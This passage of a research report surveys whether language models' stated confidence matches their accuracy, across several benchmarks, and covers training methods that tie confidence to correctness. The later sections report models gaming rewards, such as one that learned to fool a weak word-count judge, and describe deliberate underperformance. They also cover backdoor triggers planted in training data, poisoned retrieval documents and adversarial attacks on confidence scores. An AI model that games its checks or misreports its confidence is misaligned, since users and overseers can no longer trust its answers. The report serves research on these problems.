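US government life tables list the chance of dying at each age, so the researchers can calculate the correct confidence for any guess:

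true probability = Σ (from i = k − r to k + r) S(i) × q(i)

Here k is the guessed age, r is the permitted error in years, S(i) is the chance that the person lives to age i, and q(i) is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Suppose the guess is 85, the permitted error is one year, and the person has a 50% chance of reaching 84. If q is 9%, 10% and 11% at ages 84, 85 and 86, each of the three terms is about 4.5%, so the correct confidence is about 14%.

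(The registered plan was to score each guess as simply inside or outside the true range. The team switched to these probabilities later.)

Changing the permitted error makes the question harder or easier without changing its subject. When an answer could be off by up to one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it could be off by up to 20 years, the average stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

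The five reasoning models did much better than the six ordinary chat models:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of their guesses | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidences that were multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

Both groups' guesses were almost equally accurate, and the best possible guesses would have averaged only 56.8%. The chat models therefore had about as much information as the reasoning models about when people die, but were much worse at estimating how likely their guesses were to be right. Claude Haiku 3 was the extreme case, because its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Its overconfidence rose by almost exactly a point for every point by which a question got harder.

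Some reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. Another language model checked the written reasoning and found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. It found almost none in replies from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, yet their calibration errors (0.040 and 0.063) were lower than the best chat model's (0.085), so memorisation can't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage. Reasoning may not explain all of it either, since several of the chat models were also older or smaller.

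### Noise alone can produce the hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues favour noise as the explanation for the hard-easy effect, although the effect looks like a bias. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and even a perfectly calibrated model will show the effect if it can't always tell hard questions from easy ones.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on easy questions and a 50% chance on hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. The model judges the difficulty correctly three times out of four. When a question looks easy, the model's true chance of being right is

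0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

and when a question looks hard, it is 60%. The model states exactly those numbers, so it is perfectly calibrated. But an evaluator who sorts the questions by their real difficulty gets this:

| | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 75% | 90% |
| Hard questions | 65% | 50% |

The model appears 15 points underconfident on easy questions and 15 points overconfident on hard ones. An evaluator who tested it only on hard questions would call it overconfident, and a user who asked only hard questions could reasonably agree.

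So overconfidence on a hard test is weak evidence that a model overclaims in general. The overall nine-point gap is somewhat better evidence, but it also depends on the mix of questions, and a test with more school science would have produced a smaller gap.

Noise is a weaker excuse in LifeEval because each question specifies how much error is allowed. A one-year window is harder to hit than a 20-year one, and a model can infer this without any estimate of its own limits. The reasoning models mostly adjusted for this and the chat models mostly didn't, which suggests that at least part of the noise is avoidable.

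### ConfidenceBench

A test of more recent models found large differences between them. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that they couldn't enter training data. The questions are split evenly among four categories: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave each answer a probability from 0 to 100.

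Five of the 15 models had a worse (higher) Brier score than the 0.1875 for blind guessing. That baseline takes no account of accuracy, so a fairer comparison is with a model that has the same accuracy and states that accuracy every time. Its score would be accuracy × (1 − accuracy), given in the last column here:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
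| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models that did worse than blind guessing, but its confidence scores were still useful, because they did better than assuming 67% every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were about as useful as a constant. A user would have done much better to ignore Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores and assume 55% every time. Nearly all of that model's scores were close to 25% or above 80%.

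The two best models scored slightly better than the human, but this is weak evidence that models match people, because there was only one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question. The human also gained more from stating confidence than any model did, cutting the constant score by half, compared with 43% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Two hundred questions are too few to rank the top models reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score varied by about 0.012 between runs on the same questions, several times the gap between first and third place. New questions would add more variation.

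The larger differences are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's models improved with each release. The Brier score fell from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6, and from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145 for Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5 (69.0% against 70.8%), so its improvement must come from better confidence estimates. But Flash-Lite, the worst model in the study, was one of the newest.

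GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, but high effort did not improve it further (0.121).

On the questions about unknowable facts, the best models sensibly stated 25% confidence but were right noticeably more often, so they scored as underconfident. Perhaps some wrong options were easier to rule out than the question writer intended. The human got 28% of these questions right.

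### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known public figures on stated confidence come from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that makes models look more overconfident than they are. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI created the test, which contains 2,500 very difficult academic questions, more than 40% of them in mathematics. Models give an answer and a confidence, and another language model checks the answer against the reference answer.

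The calibration error on this test is not ECE. It is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = √(Σ share of answers in the group × gap²)

This gives large gaps more weight. If half the answers are in a group with a gap of 10 points and half are in a group with a gap of 50, ECE is 30 points and this measure is 36.

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had a leader with 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39 in late November 2026. The model in second place had 46.5% accuracy and an error of only 20. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* entry, which reproduces part of the board as it stood in May, identifies several of the models below them. The last column gives the approximate error of a model with the same accuracy that claimed to be 100% sure every time:

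| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second place | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77 | 95 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the second-placed model are almost equally accurate, but Gemini's calibration error is close to what it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. The second-placed model's average confidence can't have been above about 67%, because calibration error is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Its lower error doesn't prove that it was less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, because stating 47%, roughly its accuracy,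 every time would bring the error close to zero.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench. The same model can therefore look among the best or worst calibrated, depending on the test.

Calibration error on *Humanity's Last Exam* has fallen since the first results, when it was typically above 80, but much of the fall comes from higher accuracy, which leaves less room for overconfidence. In August 2025, the leading model on Scale AI's board for the exam had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have had an error of 75. The November 2026 leader has a lower error, but it is much closer to the error that constant 100% confidence would produce at its accuracy.

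### Why the exam exaggerates overconfidence

The organisers kept only questions that earlier models had failed. Several leading models had to answer a question incorrectly if it needed a written answer, or do no better than chance if it was multiple-choice. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions met these criteria.

This kind of selection can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If an examiner keeps only the 200 questions it got wrong and tests the model on them again, it will state 80% confidence and get none right, a calibration error of 80 percentage points. The first models tested on the exam had calibration errors of about that size.

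Newer models weren't used to select the questions, so the effect on them should be weaker. It probably remains, though, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes, and a question that several models got wrong is likely to mislead others.

Some of the reference answers are also in dispute. According to Wikipedia, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly replicated this finding. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked as both wrong and overconfident.

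This effect is limited, though. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam, so if 30% of those answers are wrong, that is about 5% of all the questions. Correcting them could raise a model's accuracy by five points at most, which would narrow the leader's gap without closing it. Other subjects may also have errors.

The Center for AI Safety maintains a corrected version, HLE-Rolling, and released an update in September 2026. Scale Labs describes it as a replacement to use once models reach the original exam's "noise ceiling", the score beyond which the remaining errors are mostly in the answer key.

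### Predicting success on longer tasks

Before an assistant spends an hour on a programming task, it needs to estimate its chance of finishing the whole task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested such predictions in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025). Every model was overconfident, and newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, although Anthropic's models did improve. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked.

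Models can easily be overconfident about long tasks because small risks add up. If each of 20 independent steps has a 95% chance of going right, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A model that judged the whole task by the chance of success at a typical step would be far too optimistic.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple prompts in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but on average they succeeded every time on only 85.8% of the families. A stated confidence of 97% would therefore be about right for one answer, but too high for the chance that four in a row are all right. The study measured consistency, not stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether the models could have predicted which attempts would fail.

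Published calibration figures lag behind the newest models. Scale Labs' November leaderboard lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, a new entry, but gives no figure for its calibration error. The improvement from one Claude release to the next on ConfidenceBench is a reason to expect current models to state better-calibrated confidence, but the leaderboard shows that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee this.

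### Why these figures can't be compared with AlphaFold's

These results are not directly comparable with AlphaFold's, where pLDDT had a correlation of 0.73 with measured accuracy for single residues. That correlation compares two graded quantities. For example, a residue with a pLDDT of 80 can have a measured accuracy of 77. An answer that a language model gives with 80% confidence is either right or wrong, so even an ideal confidence score will correlate poorly with the results.

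Model B, the perfectly calibrated model from the example near the start, shows how large the difference is. It states a confidence of either 90% or 50%, and the correlation between its confidence and whether it is right is only 0.44. Its probabilities contain no error, but the correlation is well below AlphaFold's 0.73 because its answers are marked as right or wrong.

LifeEval comes closer in form, since it compares a stated probability with a true one. But the reasoning models' correlation of 0.94 doesn't show that they beat AlphaFold, because the researchers deliberately varied the permitted error from one year to 20, which spread the true probabilities widely and made a high correlation easier to get. In AlphaFold's test, the spread of accuracy across residues depended on the proteins.

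A closer comparison comes from the study that treated ipTM, AlphaFold's score for how well chains fit together, as the probability that an interface met a fixed standard. Each prediction either passed or failed, just as a chatbot's answer is right or wrong. The calibration error ranged from 0.08 to 0.44, depending on the standard and the set of complexes. Michael and colleagues report errors from 0.01 to 0.57 for language models' stated confidence, depending on the model and the questions. The two ranges overlap heavily, but the cases are too different to show which score is better.

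## Can a language model's stated confidence be pushed or gamed?

A language model's stated confidence can be pushed or gamed, often with little effort. The tests in the last section mostly asked one question at a time, and nobody argued with the model or tampered with its input. Stated confidence can become less reliable when users pressure the model in conversation, when someone deliberately manipulates it, or when training rewards answers that sound sure.

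### Debates that both sides expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates on six policy motions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each debate had three rounds. After every speech, each model privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100.

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' stated chances of winning should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up putting their own chances at 75% or more.

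The team also had each model debate a copy of itself, which removes any real difference in ability. Average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the team told the models their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50.0% but rose to 57.1%. Bluffing probably doesn't explain the rise, because confidence rose about as much whether or not the opponent could see the numbers.

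Each model stated its confidence after giving its own latest speech but before reading its opponent's speech from the same round. This could make its own case look stronger, but the gap was one speech in every round, so it doesn't easily explain why confidence kept rising. The bias towards a model's own answers, described earlier, may also contribute.

A simple prompt helped. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider why their opponent might win, confidence rose by only three points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. It was still far too high on average. (The AI judges often disagreed about who had won, so the study can't say which side was overconfident in a particular debate. The averages don't depend on knowing the winner.)

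### When a user disagrees

The debaters became more confident in their own side, but a model talking to a user often gives up a correct answer. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models factual questions, then sent each a message meant to change its answer. Llama 3.1 8B changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In 23.7% of the conversations where its token probabilities rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

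The team measured calibration error before and after the message. These are averages over the three models and three sets of questions:

| Source of the confidence score | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Token probabilities | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| P(True) | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Probe trained on such conversations | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Token probabilities may have become less reliable because a model can easily repeat an answer already in the conversation, whether or not it's right. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the effect of the user's attitude from the effect of any answer the user supplied. When the user supplied an answer, right or wrong, the model often changed its own. Asking again or agreeing corrected almost no errors, and objecting without offering an alternative made answers less stable but no more accurate.

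Tran also compared different confidence scores within the same conversations with Qwen2.5 7B. Stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy was flat or rising, while token probabilities often rose. P(True) hardly changed, except when the user persuaded the model to abandon a correct answer. It then fell by 0.85 on average, which was sensible because the new answer was wrong.

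The two studies got opposite results for stated confidence in the same Qwen model. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that calibration worsened after the user's message, while Tran found that it improved. The studies used different messages and prompts, so the effect of a user's reply may depend on these.

Asking for a confidence score can make a model easier to persuade. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), this happened in 12 of 18 combinations of models and question sets. Confidence usually fell gradually before a model changed its answer, so a developer might be able to use the decline as a warning.

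### Wording and tone

Remarks unrelated to the question can also raise stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models with prompts that began with criticism, approval or irrelevant text. These openings raised the models' stated confidence without bringing it closer to their token probabilities.

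Ordinary rewording seems to matter less. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on 100 questions in two ways, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise found that stated confidence was fairly stable on average, though less so in smaller models. But correlation, like AUROC, can't detect a shift that affects every score equally.

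Obadinma and Zhu (2025) found in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* that telling a model how confident to be has a much larger effect. A developer who gives an assistant a self-assured personality might therefore raise its stated confidence without making it more accurate.

### Deliberate attacks

Obadinma and Zhu mainly studied attacks, using software that made small changes to a question, such as typos and synonyms, to find versions that lowered the model's stated confidence. The software succeeded on under 5% to about 85% of questions, depending on the model, the prompt and the type of attack, and confidence on those questions typically fell by about 20 points. For GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the attacks lowered confidence on 27% to 47% of questions, by 11 to 14 points.

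The answers often changed too, so some of the lower confidence may have been justified. Rewording the input, or averaging over altered copies of it, was a weak defence because it also changed the confidence scores for prompts that nobody had attacked. Filters designed to catch suspicious text missed most of the attacks.

Stated confidence can also stay high when it should fall. When Obadinma and Zhu used existing attacks designed to cause wrong answers, accuracy dropped but confidence fell by 5% at most. Deleting most of the words in a question changed average confidence by less than 15%. A user would want a model to become much less confident when most of the question is missing, though Obadinma and Zhu describe the small change as stability.

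False information in a document has a similar effect. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) planted errors in the documents a model used to answer questions about building rules. Accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly worded answers fell by only 4.3 points. Answers the model rated 5 out of 5 for confidence were right 91.4% of the time with clean documents and 61.6% with altered ones. With the altered documents, the ratings no longer separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.49).

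*Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) reports a larger effect from misleading text planted in the pages that a model called Jev 1.13 used to choose its actions. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 36.8%, but average confidence was still 83.4%. That gap implies a calibration error of at least 0.47, although the model was well calibrated on clean pages.

An attacker who can tamper with training data can plant a hidden trigger that changes a model's confidence. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, did this to four open models using about 2,000 multiple-choice questions. When a new question contained the trigger, the model spread its token probabilities more evenly over the options. The attack was designed to leave the top answer unchanged. With six options, an answer's probability could in principle fall from 90% to just above 17%. A system that declines to answer when confidence is low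 would then withhold correct answers.

With the simplest trigger, uncertainty rose on 97% to 100% of test questions, and conformal answer sets also grew. Any increase counted as a success, so these rates don't measure the size of the increases. On Mistral 7B, further training on clean data didn't lower the attack's success rate, and removing suspicious words lowered it only to 98%. Deleting a fifth of the model's parameters lowered it the most, to 77%.

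### How preference training can reward confidence

Stated confidence can also become inflated without an attacker. In a common form of preference training, people compare pairs of replies, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. It learns by minimising

loss = −log σ(R(preferred reply) − R(other reply))

where R is the reward model's score for a reply and σ squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. The developer then trains the assistant to produce replies with high scores. Nothing in the formula checks whether a stated confidence matches accuracy.

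Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence scores affect reward models' preferences. They attached a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a reply and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, whether the reply was good or bad. When the better of two replies had a low score and the worse one had a high score, the reward models chose the worse reply much more often than without the scores.

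Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for each point of stated confidence on a ten-point scale. An assistant then gets the most reward by stating 10 out of 10, whether its chance of being right is 60% or 20%. Under a proper scoring rule, the best number to state would depend on that chance.

Leng and colleagues also found that models gave mostly high confidence scores after preference training but used more of the scale before it. One possible reason for the bias is that the comparisons used to train reward models rarely contain stated confidences, so a reward model has little chance to learn what the numbers should mean.

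Preference training may do more to remove phrases like "I'm not sure" from a language model's answers than to add phrases like "I'm certain". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with phrases expressing certainty and −1.86 for those expressing doubt. The human preferences used to train such models were biased against phrases expressing doubt, but not in favour of phrases expressing certainty.

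Newer evidence on whether this persists is mixed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.287 in instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) and 0.191 in base models. This fits the earlier findings, but instruction tuning includes more than preference training, and only the base models had worked examples in their prompts.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model with rewards for agreeing with users. The model's calibration error rose by only 0.006, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the study measured token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, not stated confidence, which might have changed more. Claude models have also improved steadily on ConfidenceBench, which suggests that post-training doesn't have to make stated confidence worse. None of these results comes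 from testing reward models directly, so it is unclear how many of today's reward models still have the bias.

### Why this differs from protein design

A designer who searches for sequences with a high pLDDT doesn't change AlphaFold, so its scores for natural proteins stay the same. Preference training does change the language model. If it rewards high confidence, the model may state inflated numbers to every user, including those who ask ordinary questions and aren't seeking a high score.

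Designers also have independent checks, while a chatbot user usually sees only the model's own number, which training may have inflated. To address this, the developer can either change the reward or take the score from something the reward doesn't directly affect.

### Are probes and repeated sampling harder to push?

Probes and repeated sampling have some advantages over a stated number. Ordinary preference training doesn't reward a probe for giving a high score. With repeated sampling, software can ask the original question several times in new conversations, where the user's objections can't affect the answers. However, this also leaves out any useful information the user added.

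The probe in Zhang, Li and colleagues' study held up well under persuasion, but its training had included such conversations. Its overall advantage was also smaller than it looks from the calibration figures. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, its Brier score was 0.200, compared with 0.222 for token probabilities.

Tran trained a probe only on models' first answers and then left it unchanged. With Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's score rose when the model corrected an error, but it also rose on 79 of the 80 questions where the user asked again and the model repeated the same error. Llama 3 8B showed some signs of the same pattern, but in four other models this didn't replicate on new questions.

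An attacker with full access to a model can do far more damage. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. The attack changed each pixel by at most about 3% of its range to try to lower the confidence score for right answers and raise it for wrong ones. The answer itself had to stay exactly the same.

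Researchers attacked seven confidence scores, including token probabilities and several probes, on four models and three sets of questions. In 83 of the 84 combinations, the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The typical AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack and 0.09 or lower afterwards. With a threshold that normally let through 10% of wrong answers, the attack made one system accept up to 85% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected.

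The strongest version of the attack requires knowing which answers are right. A version that doesn't require this still pushed the AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than chance, for the two scores the team tested it on. Training probes to resist the attack made them more robust but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not attack repeated sampling in their main tests, so there is less evidence about how well it resists manipulation. But if the prompt includes a false document, every sample may repeat the same mistake. Training can also make a model's answers more uniform. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models often had token probabilities close to 100%, which would make repeated answers agree even when they are wrong.

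A separate model can also check the answer. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' tests, this worked when the attacker had no access to the checking model, became less reliable when the attacker could query it, and failed as badly as the internal scores when the attacker had full access. A company can keep its checking model private, but developers who use a publicly available model must assume that attackers can study it too.

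## Can training tie stated confidence to accuracy?

Training can make a language model's stated confidence closely match its accuracy on the kinds of question used in training, but the match is weaker on other kinds. In the most direct method, which copies AlphaFold's, the model answers a question and states its confidence. Software checks the answer against a key, and training then adjusts the model so that its stated confidence better matches how often it is right. Because nobody judges which reply sounds better, this method avoids the reward for sounding sure that preference training can create.

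### Why a calibration penalty isn't enough

AlphaFold's confidence output scores coordinates that it doesn't determine, whereas a language model writes both the answer and the confidence. The language model can therefore improve its calibration by giving a worse answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, designed a reward that prevents this. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward on checkable tasks is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier penalty:

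reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The extreme cases show why the first term is needed:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Brier penalty alone | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0% | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 100% | −1 | −1 |

Under the Brier penalty alone, a wrong answer with 0% confidence gets the same reward as a right one with 100%. A model that honestly states an answer's chance p of being right gets an expected reward of −p(1 − p). For an answer with a 60% chance, that is −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0.

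Adding the correctness term changes the expected reward to

p − p(1 − p) = p²

Now the 60% answer earns 0.36, an answer with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and nonsense still earns 0, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right. Reporting confidence honestly is also still best, because the added term doesn't depend on q.

The problem with the Brier penalty alone also appears in practice. When Damani and colleagues continued training a model with only that penalty, its accuracy fell from 63% to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its calibration error was also zero.

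Log loss, the other common proper scoring rule, doesn't work reliably here. With one point for a right answer, an honest model expects a negative reward unless its chance of being right is above about 65%, so nonsense pays better on harder questions. A larger reward for right answers only lowers that threshold, because log loss has no upper limit. In a toy task, where the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution, the log-loss version learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time. The Brier version guessed properly and was right 34.4% of the time. (On real questions the log-loss version didn't collapse, and did only slightly worse.)

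### What the combined reward achieved

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions whose answers require combining two paragraphs. The team removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence score.

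| | Starting model | Ordinary reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, six other sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, six other sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six other sets | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a point. It also made confidence scores better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On the six other datasets, ranging from trivia to mathematics and graduate science, calibration error halved but remained large.

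Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its own uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with that reward had an error of 0.03, which rose to 0.09 when the team stopped it from writing its analysis.

The size of the gain varies between models. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the combined reward reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23, and AUROC was only 0.58. A reward that gives half a point for "I don't know", similar to the marking schemes proposed for tests, still left calibration error at 0.31. Such a reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below one half.

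### Training the number separately

Another approach leaves the answer alone and trains only the confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model answer a question, then look at the probability it gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100. The loss is the average Brier penalty over those numbers:

loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

where qᵢ is the probability of stating i%. This resembles pLDDT, which also starts as a set of probabilities over bands. But AlphaFold's log loss rewards an accurate spread of probabilities, while ConfTuner's loss is lowest when all the probability is on the single number closest to the true chance.

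ConfTuner needs only 2,000 questions with one answer each, and training took four minutes on four GPUs. It cut Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.48 to 0.04. For Qwen2.5 7B, the error fell only from 0.63 to 0.42, so a short round of training with a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee good calibration.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that a combined reward makes its two goals interfere. Suppose a model is overconfident, but still states higher confidence when it is right. An update that makes right answers more common then also makes high confidence more common, and an update that makes high confidence rarer also makes right answers rarer. Their remedy is to reward the two parts of the output separately. The reasoning and answer earn 1 or 0 for correctness, and the confidence earns

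−|stated confidence − target|

The target combines whether this answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. That share is a steadier signal than a single result.

This reward has a flaw, because plain distance isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of the attempts are right and the blend is half and half, so the target is 85% for a right answer and 35% for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its answer is right will be off by 21 points on average if it honestly states 70%, but by only 15 if it states 85%. The paper's proof of honest reporting assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward the team used.

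On five mathematics benchmarks, Ma and colleagues found 60.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.128 with separate rewards, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 with the combined reward. Ordinary training gave 60.4% accuracy, which suggests that the combined reward lowered accuracy by about four points. But the ordinarily trained model got only 57.4% when it was also prompted to state its confidence, so the prompt may account for some of the drop.

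A later comparison found no such loss of accuracy. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with both methods and tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy was 65.3% with the combined reward, 64.7% with separate rewards and 64.2% with ordinary training. Separating the rewards may help in some set-ups, but the case that it is necessary looks weak.

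### A second model as the judge

The design closest to AlphaFold's is a separate predictor trained only to estimate whether an answer is right. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to do this from the question and the first model's full response. After training on mathematics, the predictor separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model trained with the combined reward did (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67), and both had a calibration error of 0.10.

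On unfamiliar questions, the separate predictor did worse than the model that rated its own answers, with an AUROC of 0.55 compared with 0.60. The gap was wider after training on HotpotQA, at 0.58 compared with 0.68. One possible explanation is that a model rating its own answer can use what it computed while solving the problem. Using a separate predictor also requires running two large models.

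Predictors that needed less compute did badly. A linear probe on the model's last layer reached an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA, and a small network that Ma and colleagues trained on token statistics averaged 0.58 on mathematics. A last-layer probe did better in Cacioli's tests of Gemma, reaching 0.805 on trivia questions.

Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate answers from GPT-4o. Llama's scores had an average calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's activations, so it must have relied on the question and the answer. Some of what a model learns from confidence training may therefore be which questions are hard, rather than anything about its own state.

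### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to evaluate its answer in a separate report, without using a number. The report, written after the answer, lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. Another model scores the report only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on the task can therefore keep the reward it got for cheating and get more for admitting it.

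OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure depends on how often the model broke instructions. If it broke them in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations.

In one experiment, a model had to write sentences with exact word counts, and the judge scoring them was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge often accepted it. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

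*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by the difficulty of each task. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge, trying to fool the judge is more likely to earn a reward. Admitting the trick afterwards is easy, and so is verifying an admission that points to the evidence. Training mostly changed reports on answers that did involve bad behaviour. It made the model more likely to list that behaviour as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. Results got worse on one test, which checked whether models admit to deliberately underperforming.

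Confessions mostly failed when the model was confused or hadn't detected its mistake. This is their main weakness for reporting uncertainty, because users most need a low confidence score in those cases. A confession that reports no problems is also about as hard to check as the answer itself. Confessions don't give probabilities, so nobody can calculate their calibration error.

### How much of AlphaFold's design each method copies

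| Method | What is separate from the answer | What the self-assessment is checked against |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT | A small network with its own loss | Measured accuracy of each residue, from 0 to 100 |
| Combined reward | Nothing | Right or wrong |
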